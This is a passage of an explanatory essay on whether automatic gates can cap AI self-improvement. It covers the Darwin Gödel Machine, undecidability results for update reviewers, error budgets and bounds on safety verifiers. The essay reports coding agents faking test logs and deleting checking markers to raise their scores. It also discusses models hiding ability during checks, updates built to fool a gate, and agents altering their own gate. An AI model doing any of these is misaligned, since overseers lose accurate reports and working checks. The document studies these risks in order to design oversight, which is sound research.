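On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The Polyglot search used only 50 tasks, and the score on those rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, so the gain looked larger than it was when measured on the tasks that guided the search. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a subset, of up to 200 tasks, and may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

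Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks without having seen that benchmark. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0 percent with the same model. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

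Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes but was never itself updated. Performance improved at first and then levelled off, which suggests that better coding agents were better at improving themselves. The loop was still limited, because the agents couldn't alter the procedure that chose parents and managed the archive, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

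Some agents also learned to satisfy a measure without doing the task. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, described this when it announced the system in 2025. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run, and wrote fake logs of the tests passing. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false claims. Their checking code relied on markers in the logs, and one agent improved its score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The researchers could trace this because the archive preserves each change.

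Going back to proofs wouldn't have fixed this, because a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers would raise its expected utility.

Later systems have changed what the tests measure and how much of the process the AI can rewrite. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent develops its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can modify its own procedure for making modifications. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also from 2026, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they evaluate, which matters to anyone relying on a gate because the test itself changes.

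In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that self-improvement of this kind consistently levels off, and that even the most sophisticated systems depend on outside benchmarks and criteria designed by people. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly depends on outside tests. The claim about levelling off is less certain, because much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when models were far weaker.

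In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin cites progress in formal verification and language models and proposes a return to proofs. Programs that modify themselves should, on this proposal, attach a proof to each modification. Such a proof could cover a chosen property of the system, which is a smaller task than proving, as Schmidhuber's approach required, that a rewrite beats every available alternative.

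### What the obstacle means for a cap

Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. A company or regulator that caps the AI can instead assume that the AI's formal system T is sound, much as mathematicians assume that ordinary arithmetic is. Any action with a safety proof in T is then safe, no matter which successor takes it. The company or regulator could therefore approve a whole chain of successors that reason in T, provided that each one takes only actions with such a proof, even though no AI in the chain could approve the next. The cap doesn't require the company or regulator to prove that its own assumptions are sound, which it can't do.

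This advantage disappears if the company hands the gate over to the AI. Suppose each model checks the next, and must also formally prove that the next model's checks will be right. The checker and the model it checks then reason in the same system, and the obstacle applies again. The company can avoid this by leaving the final decision to people, or to a fixed checker that the AI isn't allowed to upgrade.

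A waiting period or a limit on computing power doesn't depend on proofs of this kind. The company can make the AI wait 14 days even if the AI can't prove anything about its successor.

The obstacle also does little to slow self-improvement today. It would severely limit an AI that refused to build a successor without proof, and the chain in the table would stop after three generations. But the Darwin Gödel Machine accepted changes without proof, and AI companies don't prove that their next model will be better before they train it. A regulator could try to restore the limit by requiring a proof that each update is harmless. For now that would amount to a ban on updates, because nobody knows how to formally define harmlessness for a large neural network, let alone prove it.

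A narrower requirement might be workable, where an AI must prove only that a rewrite doesn't change the code that meters its computing power. It could prove this without trusting anything its successor might later prove, so Löb's theorem wouldn't be an obstacle. But the proof wouldn't rule out the successor finding computing power that the meter doesn't measure.

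## The proof that no automatic reviewer can judge every self-update

AI companies test a new version of a system without trying to prove that it is better, and with enough automation, the test result alone determines whether the new version replaces the old one. In their October 2026 preprint, Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test of this kind can be right about every update. Their proof uses a candidate update that is good only if the test rejects it.

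### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

As before, p is the current agent, q is the proposed replacement, and J is the true score that an improvement must raise. J need not be computable, and could be how well an agent would do over an unlimited future. The gate V is a program that reads p and q, always finishes, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It could be a reward model (a network trained to score outputs).

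The proof uses a very simple score. J is 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise J is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and let q do the following:

1. Run the gate V on p and q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

V always finishes, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V has accepted a bad update. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Line 1 requires q to have access to its own code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it can.

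A sound gate always makes the second mistake. Accepting q would make it unsound, so it rejects q, and q then outputs 1. For a sound gate, this proof establishes only the loss of one good update.

The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts the candidate, and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

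Moser and colleagues say that for a single gate this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and they claim no new mathematical technique. They add a recipe for building the failing candidate out of the gate's own code. They see it as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where an AI system learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing the task. The resemblance is loose, because the coding agents that faked their test logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments needed only a gap in the test and did not have to refer to themselves.

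### Searching for an improvement instead

A company may need only one improvement from a list of proposals, so it could skip any that are hard to judge. Moser and colleagues model this with a searcher, a program that receives p and the code of whatever generates the proposals. The searcher must always finish and return either one of the proposals or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

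Rice's theorem doesn't cover this task, but the paper's second theorem shows that no searcher can be sound and weakly complete for every generator. Suppose the generator lists a program q first and p itself in every later place. When q runs, it computes what the searcher returns for this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise.

The searcher can return only q, p or "none found", and it fails in each case. If it returns q, then q is no better than p. If it returns p, that is no improvement either. If it returns "none found", then q outputs 1 and the searcher has missed an improvement.

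### Chance, secrecy, memory and people

Real gates are often less predictable than V. A gate might flip coins, for example, and be wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. Since it always finishes, only finitely many sequences of coin flips matter. An ordinary program could work through all of them and accept a candidate if at least half the probability favours acceptance. That program would be right about every candidate, which the first theorem rules out. (The limit of one third has to hold for each candidate separately. A gate with a low average error rate over typical updates is a different matter.)

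Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an AI to construct the failing candidate, but the AI can still learn to predict the gate from past decisions, repeated queries, or leaked reviews. The proof also applies to a gate that stores earlier submissions. At any moment its memory has fixed contents, so it is an ordinary gate with its own failing candidate.

The theorem also covers pipelines in which one AI agent proposes changes, another reviews them and a third runs the tests, because a single program can simulate all three. Moser and colleagues note that the construction fails if the proposer has no information about the gate, but this is hard to arrange, since the proposer can learn something about the gate even from a record of which proposals went through.

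The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person's judgement is not a program that always finishes. The researchers present this as a design lesson rather than a loophole, since their result limits what automation can guarantee alone. This doesn't mean that people would judge updates well, and a person who always approves what the automatic check recommends adds nothing to it.

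### What time limits restore

The third theorem restores the guarantee under three limits. The searcher runs each agent for at most T steps, considers at most B proposals, and allows a fixed maximum number of steps to generate each one. It also replaces J with a bounded score, J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps.

The searcher computes the bounded score J_T(p) by running p for up to T steps. It then generates and runs each proposal in turn, and returns the first one with a higher bounded score. The search always finishes, and it finds such a proposal if one exists within the limits. If T is a million and the searcher tries up to 20 proposals, with up to 100,000 steps to generate each, the whole search takes at most 23 million simulated steps.

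The self-referring candidate, q, now runs out of time. Before it can output anything, it has to run the searcher, which runs q for up to T steps. So q needs more than T steps, and its bounded score is 0. The searcher passes over q, which is correct by the bounded score. But q would eventually output 1 if it kept running, so by the true score the searcher has missed an improvement.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Rice's theorem in the same way, by judging a modification only on its behaviour within a limited simulation. Its argument that self-improvement is possible therefore depends on the simulation being limited.

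*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proved that a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must run for roughly T steps on some programs. As in the halting proof, a program does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which it still has time to do if the checker finishes early. Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched its code for the forbidden operation.

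For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues' restored guarantee also requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation per action, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate exactly. A simulated test environment can meet these conditions but interaction with real users can't, so the guarantee covers only how an agent performs in the simulation.

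### Ten tasks and five updates

The bounded score can also be misleading even when nobody is trying to defeat the gate. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of updates, which is easiest to follow with ten tasks. The true score is the number of tasks an agent solves, however long it takes, while the bounded score counts only those it solves within the time limit.

The original agent solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each, so its bounded score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one slow task but leaves it unable to solve another.

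| Accepted updates | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each one does raise the bounded score, but the agent loses half of its ability over the same five updates. The researchers recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. They don't establish how fast the two scores can diverge when the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer checks.

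The damage in this example is limited. Every task solved within the time limit also counts toward the true score, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded one. After five updates the two scores are equal, so any further rise in the bounded score would also raise the true score. The damage has no such limit on a benchmark where agents can score points without doing the work.

### From improvement to a ceiling

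Moser and colleagues write about gates that test for improvement, while a cap may need a gate that tests for too much of it. Let J measure capability and let c be a ceiling. The gate should accept a program q exactly when J(q) ≤ c. Their proof carries over to this gate if J depends only on what programs do and if some programs are above the ceiling and others below it, although this is an inference and not a result of theirs.

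For any automatic gate, there is a candidate update that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the candidate, it behaves like a program above the ceiling, and if the gate rejects it, it behaves like a program below the ceiling. Every automatic gate is therefore wrong about some candidate, so none can test for the ceiling exactly.

Unlike the original candidate, this one requires a program that already exceeds the ceiling, so an AI without such a program can't build it. The practical counterpart is a model that can already exceed the ceiling but hides that ability during the check.

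*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) had made a similar argument in January. Majumdar concludes that no program can determine, for every agent, whether that agent qualifies as artificial general intelligence, and that an AI therefore can't certify this for its successors. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, but the paper's definition of AGI limits every agent to fixed amounts of computation, memory and time. The usual proof of the theorem needs a program that first runs another program for as long as that takes, which an agent can't do within fixed limits. The conclusion may still hold if there are infinitely many tasks, but it would need another proof.

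A time limit makes the ceiling checkable, just as it did for improvement, but the timed test still underrates slow agents, and that error is now more dangerous. A company looking for improvements would only miss some good ones, whereas a company enforcing a ceiling would let through agents it should stop. For example, the original agent in the table solves ten tasks but has a bounded score of 0, so if the ceiling were five tasks, it would pass the timed test with twice the permitted ability.

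The company could close this particular gap by cutting the agent off after T steps whenever it is used. The agent then couldn't solve the slow tasks, so its timed score on them would be its true score. The company would also have to stop the agent from saving its work and carrying on in the next session.

Watching an agent can reveal that it has exceeded a ceiling but can't rule out that it will, just as watching the program from earlier can't rule out that it will print "danger". If the ceiling is five tasks, an agent that solves six is above it, but one that fails to do so for a month might still succeed the month after. A gate that clears agents as being below the ceiling therefore needs something like a proof about the code or a limit that the company enforces.

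### A gate that rejects what it cannot clear

Moser and colleagues prove only that a gate can't be both sound and complete if it must handle every possible program. They don't claim that self-improvement can't happen, that useful gates are impossible in restricted settings, or that any existing system is broken. A gate can still reject every update it can't confirm is below the ceiling, and this may be enough for a cap.

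The gate's default for unfamiliar programs therefore matters. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that stand between a language model and the computer it controls. No automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A finite blacklist can't even block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them and it lets through everything that isn't listed. A list of permitted programs blocks everything that isn't listed, so it stops every dangerous program as long as all the programs on it are safe.

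Rejecting whatever the gate can't clear is also different from freezing the system. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gate must accept from those that it merely may accept. Applied to a ceiling, this gives three sets of updates:

- P contains every update that stays below the ceiling.
- O contains the updates within P that the company can't do without, such as security fixes.
- A contains the updates that the gate accepts.

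The gate works if O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning that it accepts everything in O and nothing outside P. An automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set between O and P is decidable, so that a program can always tell whether an update belongs to it. Freezing the system makes A empty, which is sound but blocks every update, including security fixes. A cautious gate lets those fixes through, and a developer whose update it rejects can resubmit it with better evidence.

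Any sound gate that accepts programs on the basis of checkable evidence rejects some harmless updates, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for evidence that would make the gate accept it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound gate can't accept such a program, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden operation. He built such programs for four simple gates, and each was roughly 940 characters longer than its gate.

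Rejecting that program loses nothing, since it does nothing useful. How often a gate rejects ordinary, useful updates matters more, and that has to be measured. Pérez-Acle reports that his sound methods settled 98.2 percent of the safety cases among 483,641 very short toy programs, with no mistakes. Cruder gates did worse as systems grew. One gate, tested on small abstract machines, accepted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. It let through 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but 47.3 percent of those with five.

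He also tested how often a short trial run misses an unsafe program. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the failures in the theorems come from programs written to defeat the gate and are rare among ordinary programs. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI under pressure to get its updates accepted.

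Some automatic reviewers already reject any program they can't show to be safe. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, loads small extensions called eBPF programs only if a built-in verifier can establish that they are safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs.

Nothing comparable exists for trained models, because nobody can show from a large network's weights that it is below some level of ability. A rule that accepts any change that leaves the weights alone wouldn't be sound for a ceiling on what the whole agent can do, because the Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at coding without any change to its language model. For now, a strictly sound gate would have to reject most substantial updates, which in practice would be close to a freeze. A company that wants to accept more has to rely on evidence weaker than proof.

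A sound ceiling does have one advantage over a limit on each update, because it also limits the cumulative gain. If every agent must pass the same gate, and the gate accepts only agents below c, then the hundredth accepted agent is also below c. A limit of 5 percent per update would allow a gain of 63 percent after ten updates.

### Whether safety survives the next update

A gate examines a new version that already exists. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita instead asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a safety property will survive the next rewrite, given the current version and its rule for rewriting itself.

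He assumes that what the new version does depends only on what the old one did, not on how its code was written. He also assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. He then considers the property of having the same safety status before and after the rewrite. This property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.

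That theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it. He claims that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be. Only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls narrow AI, could then receive lasting certification.

His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite deletes every answer except the one for input 0, so no rewritten program is safe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the rewritten version isn't. The undecidable part is whether the current version is safe, and he treats that as known in his conclusion.

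The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 for input 0, and each rewrite shifts the inputs by one, so the new version handles input 0 as the old one handled input 1. Now take a program that outputs 1 for input 0 and, for any other input, runs some program T and then outputs 1. This program is safe, but after the rewrite it is safe only if T halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every T.

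A system can also be certifiable while it is still changing. Under the same definition of safety, a safe program stays safe for ever if every rewrite preserves its answer for input 0, even though each rewrite can change its other answers. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply to self-modification restricted in this way. But he divides systems into certifiable ones that have stopped changing and uncertifiable ones that haven't, and this program fits neither group.

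He also points out that checking a new version takes time, and a version that is already running acts without a certificate until the check is done. A waiting period before the new version runs can prevent this if it lasts at least as long as the check.

### Whether every containment method gives something up

Gumbau Mezquita goes through five ways of containing an AI:

- restricting its actions with a monitor that uses a simple formal language
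- requiring a safety proof before it acts
- limiting how many steps ahead it plans
- cutting it off from networks and physical devices
- having another AI supervise it

He claims that any way around his theorems must give up exactly one of three things: the generality of the system or of what the monitor covers, a bounded checking time, or the exactness of the guarantee.

At least one property does have to be given up, because a method that left the AI free to become any program and always gave an exact verdict on its behaviour in finite time would violate Rice's theorem. But he doesn't prove that it must be exactly one, and his own descriptions don't support that. The proof requirement he describes blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long, and it also makes the system stop and wait after each modification.

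Supervision by another AI is an exception in his account. He argues that it takes nothing away from the agent and so doesn't contain it. An adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This holds for a supervisor that must work out for itself everything the other system might do, but one that only checks proofs can be a short, fixed program, even when an enormous system found the proofs.

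His argument against testing has a similar gap. For any checker that observes a finite number of behaviours and approves a system whenever those look right, he constructs a series of versions that pass every check and misbehave somewhere else each time. The construction works and, like the ten-task example, doesn't require an adversary. But it doesn't cover checkers that sometimes refuse approval even when everything they observed looked right. He dismisses these, arguing that they either approve nothing or reject safe systems. His own construction shows, though, that a system that looks right under observation may be unsafe. If it is safe, the refusal is only a false rejection, which a cap can tolerate.

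He also objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only systems that halt. He argues that an algorithm can check any one finite system, but no algorithm can determine for every safety rule whether it holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. A company that reviews updates one at a time has an easier task than checking all configurations, though checking even one system may take impractically long.

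Gumbau Mezquita considers the loss of some capacity for self-improvement the drawback of restricting how a system may modify itself. A cap on self-improvement is meant to cause that loss. But the restriction also unintentionally prevents some harmless work, and how much depends on the restriction a company chooses and the updates it wants to make.

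## Limits on reviewers that are allowed a small error rate

Rice's theorem rules out a gate that is right about every possible program, but few companies need one. A gate that accepts one unsafe update in a thousand may be good enough, and the theorem allows this if the error rate is an average over the updates an AI actually proposes. But a self-improving AI keeps proposing updates, so even with a low error rate, the chance that the gate has accepted an unsafe one grows over time.

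### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate accepts 1 percent of the unsafe updates submitted to it. After 100 unsafe updates, the chance that it has accepted none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 500, the chance is below 1 percent.

Medical software has the same problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies products whose makers keep submitting new versions. If each version only has to pass its own test, some bad versions get through and the product can slowly get worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under approval rules with no long-run error guarantee. Rules with such a guarantee limited it and still approved most of the useful updates.

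One way to get a guarantee is to use an error budget. The company fixes the total risk for the whole run, say 5 percent, and assigns part of it to each update. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that gives test number k a risk of 0.05/(k(k+1)). The first test gets 2.5 percent, the second gets 0.83 percent, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 5 percent. The chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is then at most 5 percent, even if the AI learns from earlier verdicts, provided that each test gives valid evidence about its update.

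Later updates face a stricter test. The hundredth is allowed a risk of only 0.0005 percent, so a useful update may fail just because it came late. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this alpha-death, and *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same loss of power in clinical trials.

### Why finite risk limits improvement

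In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can keep accepting improvements forever while its total risk stays finite. The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026, and nobody appears to have published a review, replication or criticism of it.

At step n, the AI proposes a change to its own weights. Two rates describe the gate:

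- δₙ is the false acceptance rate, the chance that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe.
- TPRₙ is the true positive rate, the chance that the gate accepts the change if it is safe.

Scrivens requires δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … to be finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens also requires TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … to be infinite, which rules out a gate that effectively stops accepting changes after a while.

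To see how the two sums are linked, suppose the gate sorts updates into kinds by how they look in its tests. Of all safe updates, some share looks like kind x, and so does some share of all unsafe updates. Suppose the safe share is never more than 20 times the unsafe share. Whichever kinds the gate accepts, its rate for safe updates is then at most 20 times its rate for unsafe ones:

TPRₙ ≤ 20 × δₙ

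If the risks add up to 1, the true positive rates add up to at most 20, however long the AI runs.

Real test scores may have no maximum ratio like this, because an extremely good score can be thousands of times more common among safe updates. But such scores are rare. Hölder's inequality, a standard way to bound sums of products, gives a weaker link:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

C and β depend on how much the safe and unsafe updates overlap. In the example below, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 work. If the company sets δₙ = 1/n², the total risk is about 1.64, and TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds on TPRₙ add up to less than 10, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however many it reviewed. Given enough overlap, the argument works whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

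Scrivens presents the pairing of the two conditions as new, but Tian and Ramdas had already published a very similar result for statistical tests in general in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). They showed that the expected number of true discoveries is finite under an error budget that shrinks in this way. An accepted improvement is a true discovery in this sense.

### Eighty-seven updates in a million

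Scrivens calculates the maximum number of safe updates that any such gate can accept in a run of fixed length. Suppose the gate gives each update a score. Unsafe updates have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and safe updates have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The separation is the gap between the means in standard deviations, which is 1.0 in this example. The AI proposes a million updates, and the total risk budget is 1.

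1. An even split gives each update a risk of one in a million. This is the best split, because each extra bit of risk spent on one update buys less than the last.
2. A normal score lies more than 4.753 standard deviations above its mean with a probability of one in a million. The gate therefore accepts only scores above 4.753.
3. For a safe update, that threshold is 4.753 − 1 = 3.753 standard deviations above the mean. A safe update exceeds it with probability 0.0000872.
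4. A million times 0.0000872 is about 87.

For N updates, budget B and separation Δ, the formula is N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal score is below z.

The figure of 87 holds only if every proposal is safe. If only half were safe, the gate would accept about 44. A budget of 1 is also lenient, because if all million updates were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average and would have a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling of 87 falls to about 2.

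The separation matters even more. Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured it for small neural networks that control a simulated arm, swimmer and runner. Each update was a random change to the network's weights. The separations were 0.091 for the arm, 0.059 for the swimmer and 0.062 for the runner. At 0.059, the threshold for a safe update is 4.753 − 0.059 = 4.694 standard deviations above the mean. The same formula gives these ceilings for a million updates and a budget of 1:

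| Separation | Safe updates accepted, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.059 | 1.3 |
| 0.091 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
| 3 | about 39,800 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

At a separation of 0, the gate cannot distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones, so it accepts one update in a million at random. The gates for the arm, swimmer and runner could do little better than that. At a separation of 5, a gate could accept more than half of all safe updates with the same error limit. We can infer little about language models from the measured separations, because those gates had to judge a controller from its weights, while companies judge language models mainly by running them.

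The companion paper also reports that eighteen gates, most of them standard classifiers, failed the two conditions when judging changes to a simulated robot's controller. Most had a fixed error rate above zero, which adds up to more than any finite budget if the run never ends, so their failure was certain before the experiment began. One retrained gate failed in the opposite way, rejecting everything after step 42.

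### Where the limit does not apply

The theorem assumes overlap, meaning that every safe update looks the same to the gate as some unsafe updates. This assumption doesn't hold for the first section's crude gate for programs that might print "danger", because that gate accepts some safe programs and no unsafe ones.

In Scrivens's setup, an update's weights determine whether it is safe, so safe and unsafe updates would not overlap for a gate that could work out all the weights' consequences. They overlap when the gate judges a summary of the update. The companion experiments support this. When Scrivens let two other gates run the full safety simulation, they accepted no unsafe changes, and their true positive rates totaled 37 and 78 over 200 steps.

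A gate can also reduce overlap by collecting more evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite error budget accepts only finitely many updates if the evidence for each one has a limited strength, and note that the limit may not apply if the evidence can grow. Their formula for a sufficient number of tests shows how much growth this takes. Suppose an update really raises the average score by 5 percentage points, and the company wants a 90 percent chance of accepting it under the 5 percent budget:

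| Update number | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 1,000 | about 25,200 |
| 1,000,000 | about 39,800 |

The millionth update needs only about four times as many tests as the first. If a company can afford that many tests, the error budget alone doesn't stop improvement.

Confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many tests. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite the code around a fixed language model. As an agent's score approaches the maximum, the remaining gains get smaller, and verifying them can take more tests than is practical.

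So far, researchers have tried error budgets only on a small scale. Wu and colleagues tested one on two updates to an image classifier. The gate accepted the first update, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and rejected the second, which made almost no difference. Those two tests used two thirds of the 5 percent budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent whose changes to itself must pass a gate with a fixed error budget. On 52 coding tasks, the added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

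Scrivens's main theorem also assumes stationarity, meaning that the distributions of gate scores for safe and unsafe updates each stay the same throughout the run. An extension allows some change, but only for risks that shrink faster. A self-improving AI could easily break the assumption. In the example with 87 accepted updates, if the AI learns to make unsafe updates that score like safe ones, the threshold stays at 4.753 but unsafe updates pass it 87 times in a million instead of once. The total risk is then 87, while the company still believes it is 1.

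Even honest developers can cause such a shift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that developers may use past results to change how they produce updates, and that earlier error guarantees hold only while the data keep the same distribution. Freezing the language model doesn't solve this, according to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), because an agent that rewrites its tools can still expand the range of changes it can make. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if the agent can also revise the gate, safeguards that worked for the old gate may fail for the new one.

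The theorem doesn't cover every way of dividing the risk budget among updates. If the risk for update n is 1/(n ln² n) from the second update on, the total is finite but the individual risks shrink very slowly. Scrivens concedes that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions. With the normal distributions above it does, so it could accept improvements forever at a finite total risk, though it would accept them very rarely. For fixed-length runs with a budget of 1, the ceiling rises only from about 33 to 87 as the number of updates goes from ten thousand to a million.

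### Proving a small region safe

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a verifier that proves that a small region around the current weights is safe. In the companion paper, for example, a controller with 240 weights steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and on the tested routes the robot stays at least 0.326 away from them. Scrivens estimated that moving the weights by one unit shifts the path by at most 44.57. If that estimate is right, changes smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, can't cause a collision on those routes. The gate only has to measure the size of the change, which took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full simulation.

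When the AI reaches the edge of the region, the full simulation checks the new controller and the verifier draws a new region around it, so the AI can eventually move far from its starting point.

Scrivens contrasts the classifier's 87 accepted updates with about 500,000 for the verifier. The comparison is unfair because the verifier's figure assumes that half of the proposed changes fall inside the proven region. Meeting that assumption for the robot controller required changes about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had judged. The companion paper reports that the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of the original size.

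Like a classifier, the verifier accepts or rejects each update. The theorem's limit does not apply to the verifier because it uses distance from a known safe point, which separates some safe updates from all unsafe ones. The limit also would not apply to a trained classifier that learned to use the same feature.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate of how fast behaviour changes with the weights. Scrivens proved bounds for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but used estimates for larger networks and in some of the smaller experiments. In a test where a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks.

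The test on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also relied on an estimate. Scrivens fine-tuned 147,456 added parameters for 30 steps, then made random changes to them. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity on new text stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

All 50 changes inside the region were safe. Of 100 changes outside it, 92 were also safe, but the verifier rejected them. The reported true positive rate of 0.352 comes from accepting 50 of the 142 safe changes. This rate depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to test inside and outside the region, so it doesn't measure how many useful updates a real gate would accept.

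Scrivens capped the region's radius at 2.53, half the size of the parameters themselves. The safety calculation alone would have given a radius of about 97, which is the perplexity margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated rate of 0.168. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 1.5 times the capped radius away. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated rate was too low, and without the cap the verifier would have accepted an unsafe change.

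The test counted a model as safe if it could still predict text, so a model that wrote fluent instructions for a cyberattack would pass. This definition is close to the opposite of what is needed for a cap on self-improvement, because better text prediction lowers perplexity, so no improvement in prediction, however large, could count as unsafe.

The companion paper used a more relevant definition of safety when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. It required the model to respond safely to a set of adversarial prompts. With 10 prompts, no check failed and the final model counted as safe. In another run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 full checks failed and the final model counted as unsafe. The verifier still accepted about three quarters of the steps without a full check.

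In principle, the same method could enforce a ceiling on capability. Suppose a model scores 50 on some test, the ceiling is 60, and moving the weights by one unit changes the score by at most 20 points. Any change smaller than 0.5 units then keeps the model below the ceiling. At a score of 59, the limit would be 0.05 units, so the permitted changes would shrink as the model approached the ceiling. But nobody has a usable proven bound on how much a large model's abilities can change with its weights, and a limit on weight changes would not prevent gains from better tools.

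### What an error budget does for a cap

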